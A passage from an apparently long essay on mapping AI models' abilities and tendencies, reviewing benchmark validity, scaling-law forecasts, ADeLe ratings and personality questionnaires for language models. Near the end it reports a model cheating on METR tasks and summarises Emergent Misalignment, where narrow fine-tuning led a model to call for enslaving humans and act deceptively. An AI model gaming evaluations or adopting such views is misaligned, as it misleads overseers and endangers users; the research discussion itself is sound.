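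Defining the system more narrowly answers the objection that nothing definite is being placed on the map, but the placement then covers fewer situations. For example, a position measured in the first message of a conversation may not hold after a hundred more.

Careful definition can't remove every source of instability either. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that AI systems are markedly sensitive even to small changes that aren't designed to trick them, and argues that these systems break assumptions carried over from testing people. An examiner who rewords a sum for a child usually expects the same answer. Rewording a question for an AI system can change the answer, so a mapmaker should try many wordings and plot the results as a region instead of a single point. If the regions for two models overlap almost completely, the map gives no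 good reason to rank one above the other.

### Whether the label fits

Even when it is clear what a map places, its axes may not measure what their names suggest. This problem of construct validity affects every measured map whose author wants to say more than "this system scored well on these questions". For example, an exam that forbids calculators tends to use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers, so "arithmetic" would be too broad a label for the axis.

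Many test designers give little attention to whether their tests measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% may overstate how common such evidence is, because it includes papers that merely suggested their design was closer to what users want. The reviewers also had to make many judgement calls, and when two of them coded the same paper they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

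This neglect may stem partly from a difference in aims. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), psychometricians assume that hidden qualities produce people's answers, whereas the designers of AI benchmarks mostly want to rank models. A ranking needs a theory of what produces the scores only when someone claims that it ranks models by reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a label needs. Borsboom sets a strict standard, under which the quality a label names must exist and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is hard to defend for language models, because it's unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning instead of merely behaving as if it did. He prefers a standard that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On their account, a quality gets its meaning from its expected relations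 to other qualities, and researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores show those relations.

To measure reasoning, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Researchers would write down their predictions in advance, for instance that reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. They would then design tests of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether the predictions hold across the models on a leaderboard.

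Some of these checks would be too easy to pass, because differences in model size can make nearly any two tests correlate. A link between reasoning and working memory would therefore be weak evidence that either label fits. The check that expects no link with emotional intelligence is much harder to pass. The population argument also applies, since a pattern across a leaderboard may not hold when developers change a single model.

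Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that any real causal structure would produce correlations, so finding the expected ones is at least necessary. Even if there is no such structure, he thinks finding them gives some justification for describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology. This is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but in making it he concedes the sceptic's point that a well-chosen label may only describe a model.

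The expected relations may also fail to appear. Freiesleben mentions studies suggesting that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, contrary to the theory of human abilities. Either the tests are bad or the theory doesn't fit language models, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because AI researchers are still learning how to validate them. But he accepts that reasoning may have a different place among a model's abilities than among a person's. Researchers would then have to revise the network, which would change the meaning of "reasoning", because the network defines it. If they revise the network every time the data don't fit, the axis labelled "reasoning" will no longer measure what readers understand by the word.

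## Whether a position forecasts performance on new tasks

A map with doubtful labels can still be useful if it forecasts which tasks a model will fail. A hospital can use such a forecast without settling what "reasoning" means in a language model. But it should check how new the tasks were when researchers tested the map. After seeing a model answer a thousand algebra questions, researchers can predict its answer to another much more easily than its performance on a kind of task it has never attempted.

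### Forecasts from three components

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, mapped 77 language models from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in the scores, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming.

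The 97% describes scores that the team already had, so it isn't a forecast. To make forecasts, Ruan and colleagues assumed that a model's position on the components determines how well it does on other, more complicated tasks, whichever family it belongs to. Families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, into a better position. In symbols,

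log-odds of an error ≈ β · S + α

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

Here S is the model's position and C is its training compute. The numbers β and α depend on the task and are the same for every model, while θ and ν depend on the model family.

Suppose only one component, S, matters, and the log-odds of an error on a task are 1 − 2S. A model at S = 0 gets 27% of the questions right, a model at S = 1 gets 73%, and a model at S = 2 gets 95%. The log-odds fall by 2 at each step, so someone who had tested only the two weaker models could have forecast the third model's score. On a chart of scores, though, the rise from 27% to 73% might look like an ability that appeared suddenly.

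Ruan and colleagues fitted such formulas to weaker models and used them to forecast stronger ones. Using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they accurately forecast several abilities that other researchers had described as appearing suddenly. Results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on tasks that take many steps, a forecast Ruan and colleagues call precise. The formulas also forecast the gains stronger models would get from reasoning step by step, or from answering several times and keeping the most common answer. Ruan and colleagues registered their formulas in advance so that results from later models could contradict them.

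There was no public figure for GPT-4's training compute, so its position on the map came from its own scores on simpler benchmarks. Those scores, from tests that are easy to run, were used to forecast its results on tests that are harder to run. This is useful, but less impressive than forecasting GPT-4's performance before it had been tested at all.

The second formula is needed to forecast a model's position before anyone has tested the model. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). R² is the share of the variation that a forecast accounts for, from 0 for guessing the average every time to 1 for a perfect forecast. But open families often come in only three to five sizes, and a straight line can easily pass close to so few points.

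### What harder splits did to an accurate forecast

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) found that forecast accuracy depends heavily on which results are withheld from the predictor. They used 56,143 results from 51 models in six families on 313 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. The predictor forecast each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When Ye and colleagues withheld results at random, a small neural network predicted them with an R² of 0.95.

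Predicting a missing result is easier than it sounds because the training data probably include very similar results. If the missing result is a model's score with two worked examples, for instance, the data probably include its scores on the same task with one example and with three. Ye and colleagues therefore made the test harder. They first withheld every result for certain pairs of model family and task, and then every result for a whole group of families on a whole group of tasks. Even then, the training data included those families' results on other tasks and other families' results on those tasks.

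| Predictor | R², random results withheld | R², pairs of family and task withheld | R², whole blocks withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level for each model and one for each task | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus hidden factors | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Average of the most similar models | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The predictor in the top row adds a model's general level to a task's easiness, so it is in effect a map with a single axis. The hidden factors add more axes, which raise R² by 0.10 on the random split but by less than 0.04 on the hardest split, where whole blocks are missing. On the hardest split, they may also have made the predictor worse at ranking models on a given task. The average correlation between forecasts and results within a task fell from 0.51 to 0.47 when they were added, although a difference that small could be chance.

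Predicting a model's missing scores from its most similar neighbours worked well, and better than either. Nobody had this kind of evidence for the fluent chatbot's supposed human traits. The neural network did best, perhaps because it could use a model's size as a quantity. The simpler methods used size only to tell one model from another.

None of these splits tested the predictor on a model larger than the others in its family. When Ye and colleagues withheld every result for the largest GPT-3 model, R² fell to 0.70. For the largest model in Google's PaLM family, it was 0.15, hardly better than guessing the average, and the typical error was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a tenth of the large PaLM model's results to the training data raised R² to 0.68. Ruan and colleagues had some results for GPT-4 before they forecast the rest, which may be one reason their forecast was much better.

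Forecasts also depend on which tasks are used to place a model. Ye and colleagues used 24 tasks from BIG-bench Hard, a popular selection of difficult tasks that was never meant for forecasting, to predict results on the rest of BIG-bench. The forecasts had a small Google model beating GPT-3 Large on 20% of tasks, losing on 10%, and tying on the rest. GPT-3 Large actually won on 30% and lost on 14%. A different set of 24 tasks, chosen to represent all of BIG-bench, ranked the two models correctly.

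### How ADeLe rates a question

These methods need results from models already tested on a task. ADeLe is meant to forecast whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly, even if no model has been tested on that kind of question. Zhou and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. The figures here come from the preprint, which covers 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

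Of the 18 scales, 11 cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other minds, and five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday customs. The other two cover sources of difficulty that have little to do with the thinking a question needs. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or online. Volume reflects how long a fully competent person would take to answer, on a logarithmic scale.

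The volume scale accounts for tasks that are harder only because they are longer. A model that gets each easy sum right 95% of the time will get ten of them all right only about 60% of the time, even though ten sums need no more mathematical skill than one. Without a volume scale, a predictor might attribute the extra failures to weak arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues also record a nineteenth number, unguessability, which is the chance that a guess would be wrong. For a question with four options, it is 75%.

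GPT-4o rates each new question. It receives the written rules for one scale, with three example questions for each level, and reasons step by step before choosing a whole number from 0 to 5, where 5 means "5 or more". The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and one in a thousand at level 4.

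One of the preprint's examples fits this rule badly. In the Sally–Anne task, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the test is whether someone realises that Sally will look for it where she left it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this task may be level 4 for modelling other minds, but most children can pass it by age five. The levels could still put questions in a useful order, but a "4" on one scale may not be as hard for people as a "4" on another.

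Five of the paper's authors checked the ratings on 50 questions for each scale, with three people rating each question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with their final consensus averaged 0.86. People who know the rules can therefore apply them consistently, and so can GPT-4o. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders had done the checking.

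The questions are also more clear-cut than most of what people ask a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that call for long passages or have several valid answers. They then removed over a quarter of the original 21,996 questions, either because GPT-4o judged them ambiguous, subjective or wrongly answered in the source, or because two AI graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

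### Training the predictor

All 15 models answer every question, and AI graders mark the answers right or wrong. For each model, Zhou and colleagues then train a predictor that takes a question's 19 numbers and returns the probability that the model will answer it correctly.

The predictor is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. A tree might check whether a question's demand for logical reasoning is above 3, then whether its demand for mathematical knowledge is above 2, and so on until it places the question in a group of similar ones for which the model's success rate is known. The trees learn from different samples of questions, so averaging their predictions evens out their individual mistakes.

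Zhou and colleagues compared their random forest based on ratings with two predictors that use the wording of the question instead. One was another random forest, which received word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small Llama model trained to predict success from the question's text. The Llama predictor took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the one based on ratings took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the work of rating the questions.

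### Accuracy, and what AUROC measures

OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would be right 84% of the time but would never warn of a failure. To avoid rewarding this, Zhou and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a coin toss or a constant prediction scores 0.5.

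Suppose a predictor gave a 90% and a 60% chance of success to two questions that the model got right, and 70% and 20% to two that it got wrong. Matching each success with each failure makes four pairs. The predictor gave the success the higher chance in every pair except the one with 60% and 70%, so its AUROC is three out of four, or 0.75.

Zhou and colleagues tested the predictors on new questions from tasks in the training data, on withheld tasks, and on withheld benchmarks. The averages in the table give more weight to models that answered more questions correctly.

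| Predictor | New questions, seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings, average of all models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama reading the question, average | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings, average | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 19 ratings, GPT-4o only | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 19 ratings, o1 only | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict performance no better than a language model that reads the question, but they begin to help on new tasks. Word embeddings do slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks, presumably because words associated with success in one benchmark are associated with failure in another. A high demand for logical reasoning, by contrast, makes a question harder in both.

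The predictor based on ratings also gives more reliable probabilities. When a predictor gives questions a 70% chance of being answered correctly, the model should get about 70% of them right. On unseen benchmarks, the probabilities from the ratings-based predictor were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for the Llama predictor.

An AUROC of 0.75 means that one pair in four is ranked in the wrong order. That would be a poor basis for letting a model work unsupervised, but people may predict much less accurately. Zhou and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance.

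In its account of the *Nature* paper, the ADeLe Team says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. That figure matches the preprint's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but AUROC is not the percentage of correct predictions, and the 0.88 applies to new questions from tasks used to train the predictor. For unseen tasks, the corresponding AUROC is 0.85.

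The test on unseen benchmarks may also be easier than it sounds. The 20 benchmarks come from only nine sources, and six of the benchmarks belong to one collection about time, covering dates, durations and the order of events, so a predictor tested on one of the six may have trained on the other five.

A bigger worry is that most of the method's advantage on unseen benchmarks comes from older types of model, not from reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before answering. The ratings beat the Llama predictor by 0.83 to 0.74 for GPT-4o, but only by 0.71 to 0.70 for o1. Both predictors scored 0.70 for the largest DeepSeek reasoning model in the study.

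Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. If a model succeeds on most questions even at level 5, the ratings do little to separate its successes from its failures. Their proposal to extend the scales to level 10 might solve the problem, but the models of 2026 are stronger than o1, so testing them requires harder questions even more. The preprint's questions also have single, checkable answers, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of them test dynamic interaction or adaptive decisions. The results therefore give little indication of how well the method would forecast the performance of an agent that works for hours with tools, where an early mistake changes every later step.

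### How much the cognitive scales contribute

A predictor given the 19 ratings might do well by relying mostly on atypicality, volume and unguessability rather than the cognitive ratings, since a model could fail long, unusual questions whatever abilities they need. Zhou and colleagues trained predictors on these three ratings alone, on the other 16, and on the six that had contributed most to the original forecasts.

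| Ratings used | New questions, seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 16 for abilities and knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Atypicality, volume, unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

On unseen benchmarks, the three non-cognitive ratings alone achieve more than half of the full predictor's improvement over chance. Arguably, then, much of the forecast doesn't depend on knowing which abilities a question needs. Still, adding the other 16 ratings to these three improves AUROC by about 0.10 in every column, whereas adding the three to the 16 improves it by less than 0.02.

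The two groups' contributions don't add up neatly because the groups overlap. Questions that take a long time, or that rarely appear elsewhere, also tend to require more knowledge and reasoning, so a rating of volume partly measures those demands too. The 0.10 is the best estimate of what the cognitive and knowledge scales add, because it excludes everything that the three cruder ratings could already predict.

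The six most useful ratings forecast performance on unseen benchmarks almost as well as the full set does. They cover logical reasoning, forming new concepts, picking out relevant information, judging the limits of one's knowledge, knowledge of subjects like mathematics and computer science, and how hard the answer is to guess. The selection used results from the same collection of questions, so it may slightly overstate how well these six work.

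The preprint doesn't compare its predictor with an obvious alternative, one that uses a single rating of difficulty. GPT-4o could rate each question's overall difficulty, and a predictor could learn from that rating alone. A model's average score is no substitute because it gives every question the same chance of success, and so has an AUROC of 0.5. Beating the average shows that the preprint's ratings contain information about individual questions. To show that several axes are better than one, Zhou and colleagues would have to beat a predictor that uses one good axis.

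### What the profile alone can forecast

The random forest learns directly from a model's record of right and wrong answers and never receives the model's ability profile. Its success is therefore evidence that rating questions on several scales is useful, but not direct evidence that a model's position on those scales forecasts anything.

Zhou and colleagues test the position in an appendix. For each scale, they put the model's ability and the question's demand into the same kind of S-shaped formula they use to estimate abilities, with the steepness set to 1. This gives the chance of success if only that scale mattered. They then combine the 18 chances and the chance of guessing correctly into one number. An ordinary average would let strengths make up for a weakness too easily, so they also try averages that give more weight to low values. Their best results come from a compromise between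 the ordinary average and the geometric mean.

With this formula the average AUROC is 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the random forest on new questions from tasks it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues don't describe holding out any questions for the test, and the profiles come from the same collection, so 0.76 may be too high. It is close to the 0.74 that the random forest reached using only the three non-cognitive ratings.

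The formula can predict success on a task that a system should fail. In Zhou and colleagues' example of predictable failure, a system with four abilities scores 2 on the second, where the task demands 4. Its chance of success is 12% on that scale alone, but the compromise average over all four scales gives about 57%. Taking the lowest of the four chances would predict failure here, though in their tests the averages that gave the most weight to the weakest scale had a lower AUROC.

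The profile has some advantages over the forest. Anyone can see how a forecast follows from it, and a developer can compare two models without training a predictor for either. It is also fairly stable. The 15 profiles hardly changed when Zhou and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the collection, leaving 6,179 questions. But an engineer who only wants to know whether a model will succeed is better off using the model's record of answers and ignoring its place on the map.

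### One axis, and the conventions behind it

Maps with a single axis are easier to read than an 18-part profile, and they can also be used to forecast. For example, once a few results have fixed a new model's level on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the index gives an expected score for that model on every other benchmark it includes. It can't do this for a benchmark that no model has taken, because it estimates a benchmark's difficulty from models' results. Zhou and colleagues can forecast performance on untried questions because GPT-4o rates each question by reading it. A single difficulty rating made the same way would also allow such forecasts.

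METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a different single axis: task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Task length is close to ADeLe's volume scale, which Zhou and colleagues class as extraneous to a question's cognitive demands. It can still be a useful guide to difficulty, since longer tasks usually demand more of every ability, but it doesn't show which ability will fall short first.

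A model's place on such an axis can depend on the scoring rule. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. A company that wants honest work should count cheating as failure, while someone who wants to know how far the model could get by any means might count it differently, without either being wrong about the model.

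The harness can matter as much as the scoring. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The first figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under the same conditions, while the second is more useful to a customer who will use those features.

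A benchmark score depends on how hard the questions are. The ADeLe Team reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another. An ability level is the demand at which a model succeeds half the time, and it is supposed to stay the same however many easy questions the test includes.

But ADeLe's levels also depend on a convention. To fit each curve, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half of the total weight. This makes little difference if a model's success falls steeply between levels 1 and 5. If a strong model still succeeds on most questions at level 5, no real data show where its success drops to half, so the imaginary result largely determines that point. Moving the imaginary result to level 10 would lower the model's estimated ability, even with the same answers.

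## Whether a position forecasts character and conduct

A company that gives a language model access to its email needs to know what the model will do as well as what it can do. A model may be able to request confirmation before deleting a folder but not do so. Researchers call such tendencies propensities.

More ability rarely makes a model worse at a task, but a model can be too cautious, asking permission for trivial edits, or not cautious enough, deleting a folder it should have kept. The right amount of caution also varies by task, so a forecaster has to know both where a model lies on the axis and which part of the axis suits the task. Tendencies are also easier to change than abilities, since one line in a prompt can make a model more cautious but can't teach it organic chemistry.

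### A curve with two sides

The S-shaped curve behind ADeLe's ability levels can only rise with ability, so it can't represent a tendency that does harm at both extremes. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves together, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − b₁)) × σ(a′(b₂ − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and θ is the model's propensity, such as how strongly it avoids risk. The model is most likely to succeed at the task when θ is between b₁ and b₂, and r is half the width of that range. The first factor is small when the propensity is too weak, and the second is small when it is too strong. Dividing by σ(a′r)² makes the chance of success exactly 1 in the middle of the range. The steepness a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curve steeper for narrow ranges and keeps the chance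 of success near 50% at both limits.

One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. On a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk, the range for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a set to 1, a model at −1 is certain to choose the $30 gamble. A model at 0 chooses it about 90% of the time, and a model at 1 about 54%. A model at 2 chooses it only 17% of the time and usually takes the safe $10 instead. A model below −3 also fails, because it takes the 1% chance of $500.

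If the upper limit is infinite, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary ability curve, so an ability is the special case with no upper limit.

A single ideal point could not replace the two limits. On some questions a preference for red over blue makes no difference, so a model with any value of θ succeeds, while on others only a perfectly neutral model does. Both ranges are centred on zero and differ only in width.

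In the gambling example, "success" means choosing the option with the highest average payout. But someone who needs exactly $10 for the bus home could sensibly take the $10, even if another option pays more on average. The limits therefore depend on a judgement about how people should act, which a scale for arithmetic hardly needs.

### Whether propensities improve the forecast

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the formula on four tendencies: preferring red things to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. For each tendency they wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions, easy enough that a wrong answer should reflect the tendency rather than a lack of ability. GPT-4.1 assigned each question its two limits on a scale from −3 to 3. Twelve models then answered the questions once without special instructions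 and once under each of seven prompts, which called for preferences ranging from one extreme to the other. Each model's right and wrong answers under each condition gave an estimate of θ.

In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the instructed level and the measured level was at least 0.9. Most of the exceptions were for introversion, where only four of the twelve models reached that figure. The scale can therefore detect a deliberate change, but this is an easy test because the prompts nearly dictate the answers. The prompt for strong risk aversion tells the model to take the safe option unless, for example, the risky one is worth more than twice as much on average.

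The scores without instructions matter more to a customer, and some of them are odd. Without instructions, the small Llama 3.2 model scored −2.79 for risk, close to the reckless end of the scale. When prompted to seek the greatest possible upside, it scored −0.27, nearly neutral. These scores are hard to interpret as measurements of the same appetite for risk. The model has 3 billion parameters and may have been confused by the questions or the instructions, in which case the formula would count its confusion as a preference.

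The team tested whether propensities help with prediction, using the random forests that Zhou and colleagues had used with ADeLe. The first test had 360 questions, each with a passage, and half of the passages did not contain the answer. The correct response in those cases was to say so, so a tendency to overclaim, or ultracrepidarianism, should matter. Across the paper's results for nine models under three prompts each, the average AUROC was 0.667 with ADeLe's 18 ratings alone and 0.683 with a rating for ultracrepidarianism added. The extra rating helped in 18 of the 27 cases.

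A second test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure a tendency, including law-school and civil-service examinations. On new questions from benchmarks the predictor had already seen, adding ratings for three propensities raised the AUROC by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When a whole benchmark was missing from the training data, the gain was 0.019, meaning that the predictor put about two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. Prediction improved for ten of the twelve models, a result that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0068).

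These are real forecasts, but as with ADeLe's random forest, they are not forecasts from a model's position, because the predictor never receives θ.

It is also unclear why a rating for extraversion should help to predict answers in a law-school admission test. A wide range might simply mark a question with one clearly best answer, which any model would find easier. Ratings for an irrelevant tendency would have been a good control, and the team already had one in the preference between red and blue. The team left it out of the second test because it has no natural counterpart in real tasks, but that is why it would have been useful as a control.

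### Whether human traits reappear in models' answers

Psychologists already have maps of character for people. The best known, the Big Five, has axes for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Many researchers have given Big Five questionnaires to language models, because doing so takes minutes and always produces a score.

Comparing that score with a person's requires measurement invariance. Each question must have the same baseline and the same loading on its trait in both groups, so that a person and a model with equal levels of the trait give the same answer on average. One widely used questionnaire asks people whether they would be afraid to travel in bad weather, and more emotional people tend to agree more strongly. A chatbot never travels, so its answer may depend on something else, such as how cautiously its training taught it to write. If so, a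 4 from a chatbot and a 4 from a person don't mean the same thing. To check for invariance, researchers first confirm that the questions fall into the same groups in both populations, and only then compare loadings and baselines.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, could not get past the first stage. They gave two questionnaires to 365 British adults and ran each questionnaire about 400 times on each of three OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The HEXACO-60 has 60 statements for six traits, and the other questionnaire has 42 statements about dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. The team changed the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to make the models' answers vary.

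GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements every time, which ruled out factor analysis. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, answers to the dark questionnaire had too little in common to form any factors. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-trait structure produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4.

When Peereboom and colleagues derived factors from the data without specifying them in advance, the human answers mostly grouped as the theory predicts. For both GPT models, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, where agreeing counts against the trait. These statements had nothing else in common. One possible cause is a tendency to agree or disagree regardless of a statement's content.

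On average, all three models scored higher than the human sample on extraversion, agreeableness and openness, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored higher on sadistic cruelty. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for honesty and humility rose with its scores for psychopathy (a correlation of 0.41), whereas in people one falls as the other rises (−0.57), so its high average for cruelty may not mean that it is dangerous.

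The team had fixed the six-trait structure in advance, so this was a failed prediction. The failure is less clear-cut, though, because the structure also fitted the human answers poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.75.

### The case for questionnaires

The best-known defence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), a later version of which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They found that some models' personality scores were reliable and valid under particular prompts, especially for larger models trained to follow instructions. They also reported that prompts could shape a model's personality, and that the shaped traits showed in social media posts the model then wrote.

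Their method suggests a strong reply to the phantoms result. They asked models to answer in the role of many differently described people, so the answers came from something like a population. Changing the temperature makes one character's answers more or less random, which is closer to questioning the same person 400 times. There is no reason to expect that to reveal the traits that distinguish people from one another.

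Peereboom and colleagues admit that a model may be more like an individual than a population. They argue that honesty and the dark traits should still be linked in the usual direction even then. That doesn't follow, because a pattern across people need not hold within any one of them, as Borsboom and colleagues argued about intelligence. This also applies to small fluctuations in one person's answers.

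The phantoms result is therefore weak evidence that models lack traits. It is better evidence against the common practice of giving a model a questionnaire, averaging its answers and comparing the result with human norms. Peereboom and colleagues also object to Serapio-García and colleagues checking validity by correlating total scores. GPT-4 passed a check of that kind, because its honesty scores fell as its scores for dark traits rose, even though its individual answers did not form sensible groups.

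Even if the defence succeeds, it shows only that a model can write consistently as a described character, both in questionnaire answers and in prose. A company with a model in its email system wants to know whether the character carries over to the model's decisions.

### Self-description and behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues tested this directly in *The Personality Illusion* (2025). They first compared six small models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. By the usual standards of questionnaire research, the trained models had acquired personalities. Their answers varied about 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on a self-control questionnaire. Their traits also correlated much as they do in people, with conscientious answers tending to accompany higher self-control and neurotic answers lower self-control.

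Twelve trained models, from 1.5 billion parameters up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In one, they decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, where good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In another, they answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after a user gave the opposite opinion, and were scored on whether they switched to the user's side. Other tasks measured stereotyping, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its confidence stayed the same on a second look.

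Han and colleagues also made forecasts, using earlier studies of people to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a task. For example, they expected more risk-taking with more extraversion. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the predicted direction, about what guessing would give (50%).

Larger models did somewhat better. The share of links that ran in the same direction as in humans was 43 to 50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, the only one clearly above chance. This fits the claim by Serapio-García and colleagues that questionnaires work better on larger models, although one model out of twelve is weak evidence for it.

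The figures for single models are limited because they compare a model only with itself, over 27 runs that differed in prompt wording, temperature and chance. If a model's self-reported agreeableness hardly changes between runs, there is little variation for its behaviour to correlate with. A buyer choosing between two models needs a comparison between them, to learn whether the one that describes itself as more agreeable will give way more often. The study also tested no people on the same tasks, so we don't know how well questionnaires would have predicted human behaviour on them.

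A second experiment avoids the first of these problems because it changed the models' self-descriptions a great deal. Han and colleagues told the models to be agreeable or self-controlled, using three styles of prompt. They then tested how well each score predicted whether the prompt had been used, where a coefficient of zero meant no predictive value. The coefficients were between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness, but between −0.05 and 0.32, and mostly indistinguishable from zero, for giving way to the user. The self-control prompt likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on the card game.

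The intervention also had odd effects on the questionnaire scores. Self-reported conscientiousness moved more than self-control did, and agreeableness and openness fell, although all of these had risen together in the ordinary runs. The borrowed axes therefore do badly on the intervention test, since pushing a model along one of them moved others in unexpected directions and left its behaviour roughly unchanged.

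Prompts did alter choices in the propensity experiments, where models became more or less willing to gamble as instructed. The difference is most likely because those prompts gave a rule for choosing, while "be agreeable" requires the model to infer what an agreeable character would do in a moral dilemma. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Anyone who wants to forecast a model's decisions should measure its decisions rather than rely on its description of itself.

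### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Developers often train a finished model further on a narrow set of examples, a step called fine-tuning. This can change how the model behaves on subjects far removed from the examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, to write code with security holes without telling the user. On questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or acted deceptively. When the team changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, this misconduct did not appear. The code was the same, so the difference in behaviour depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

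Before publication, Betley and colleagues asked researchers to judge how surprising each result on a long list would be, with the actual results mixed in among other possible ones. The researchers found the actual results highly surprising. No map of model character in use at the time had led the field to expect that training a model on insecure code would make it express contempt for humanity.

Researchers can use a map to explain the result by saying that a model has a region for malicious characters and that insecure code pushed it there. This may well be right, and it suggests experiments on the model's internal activations. But researchers gave this explanation after seeing the result. If the fine-tuned models had written bad code but remained polite about everything else, researchers could have explained that with the same map by placing careless programming far from malice.

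### A line from one subject to another

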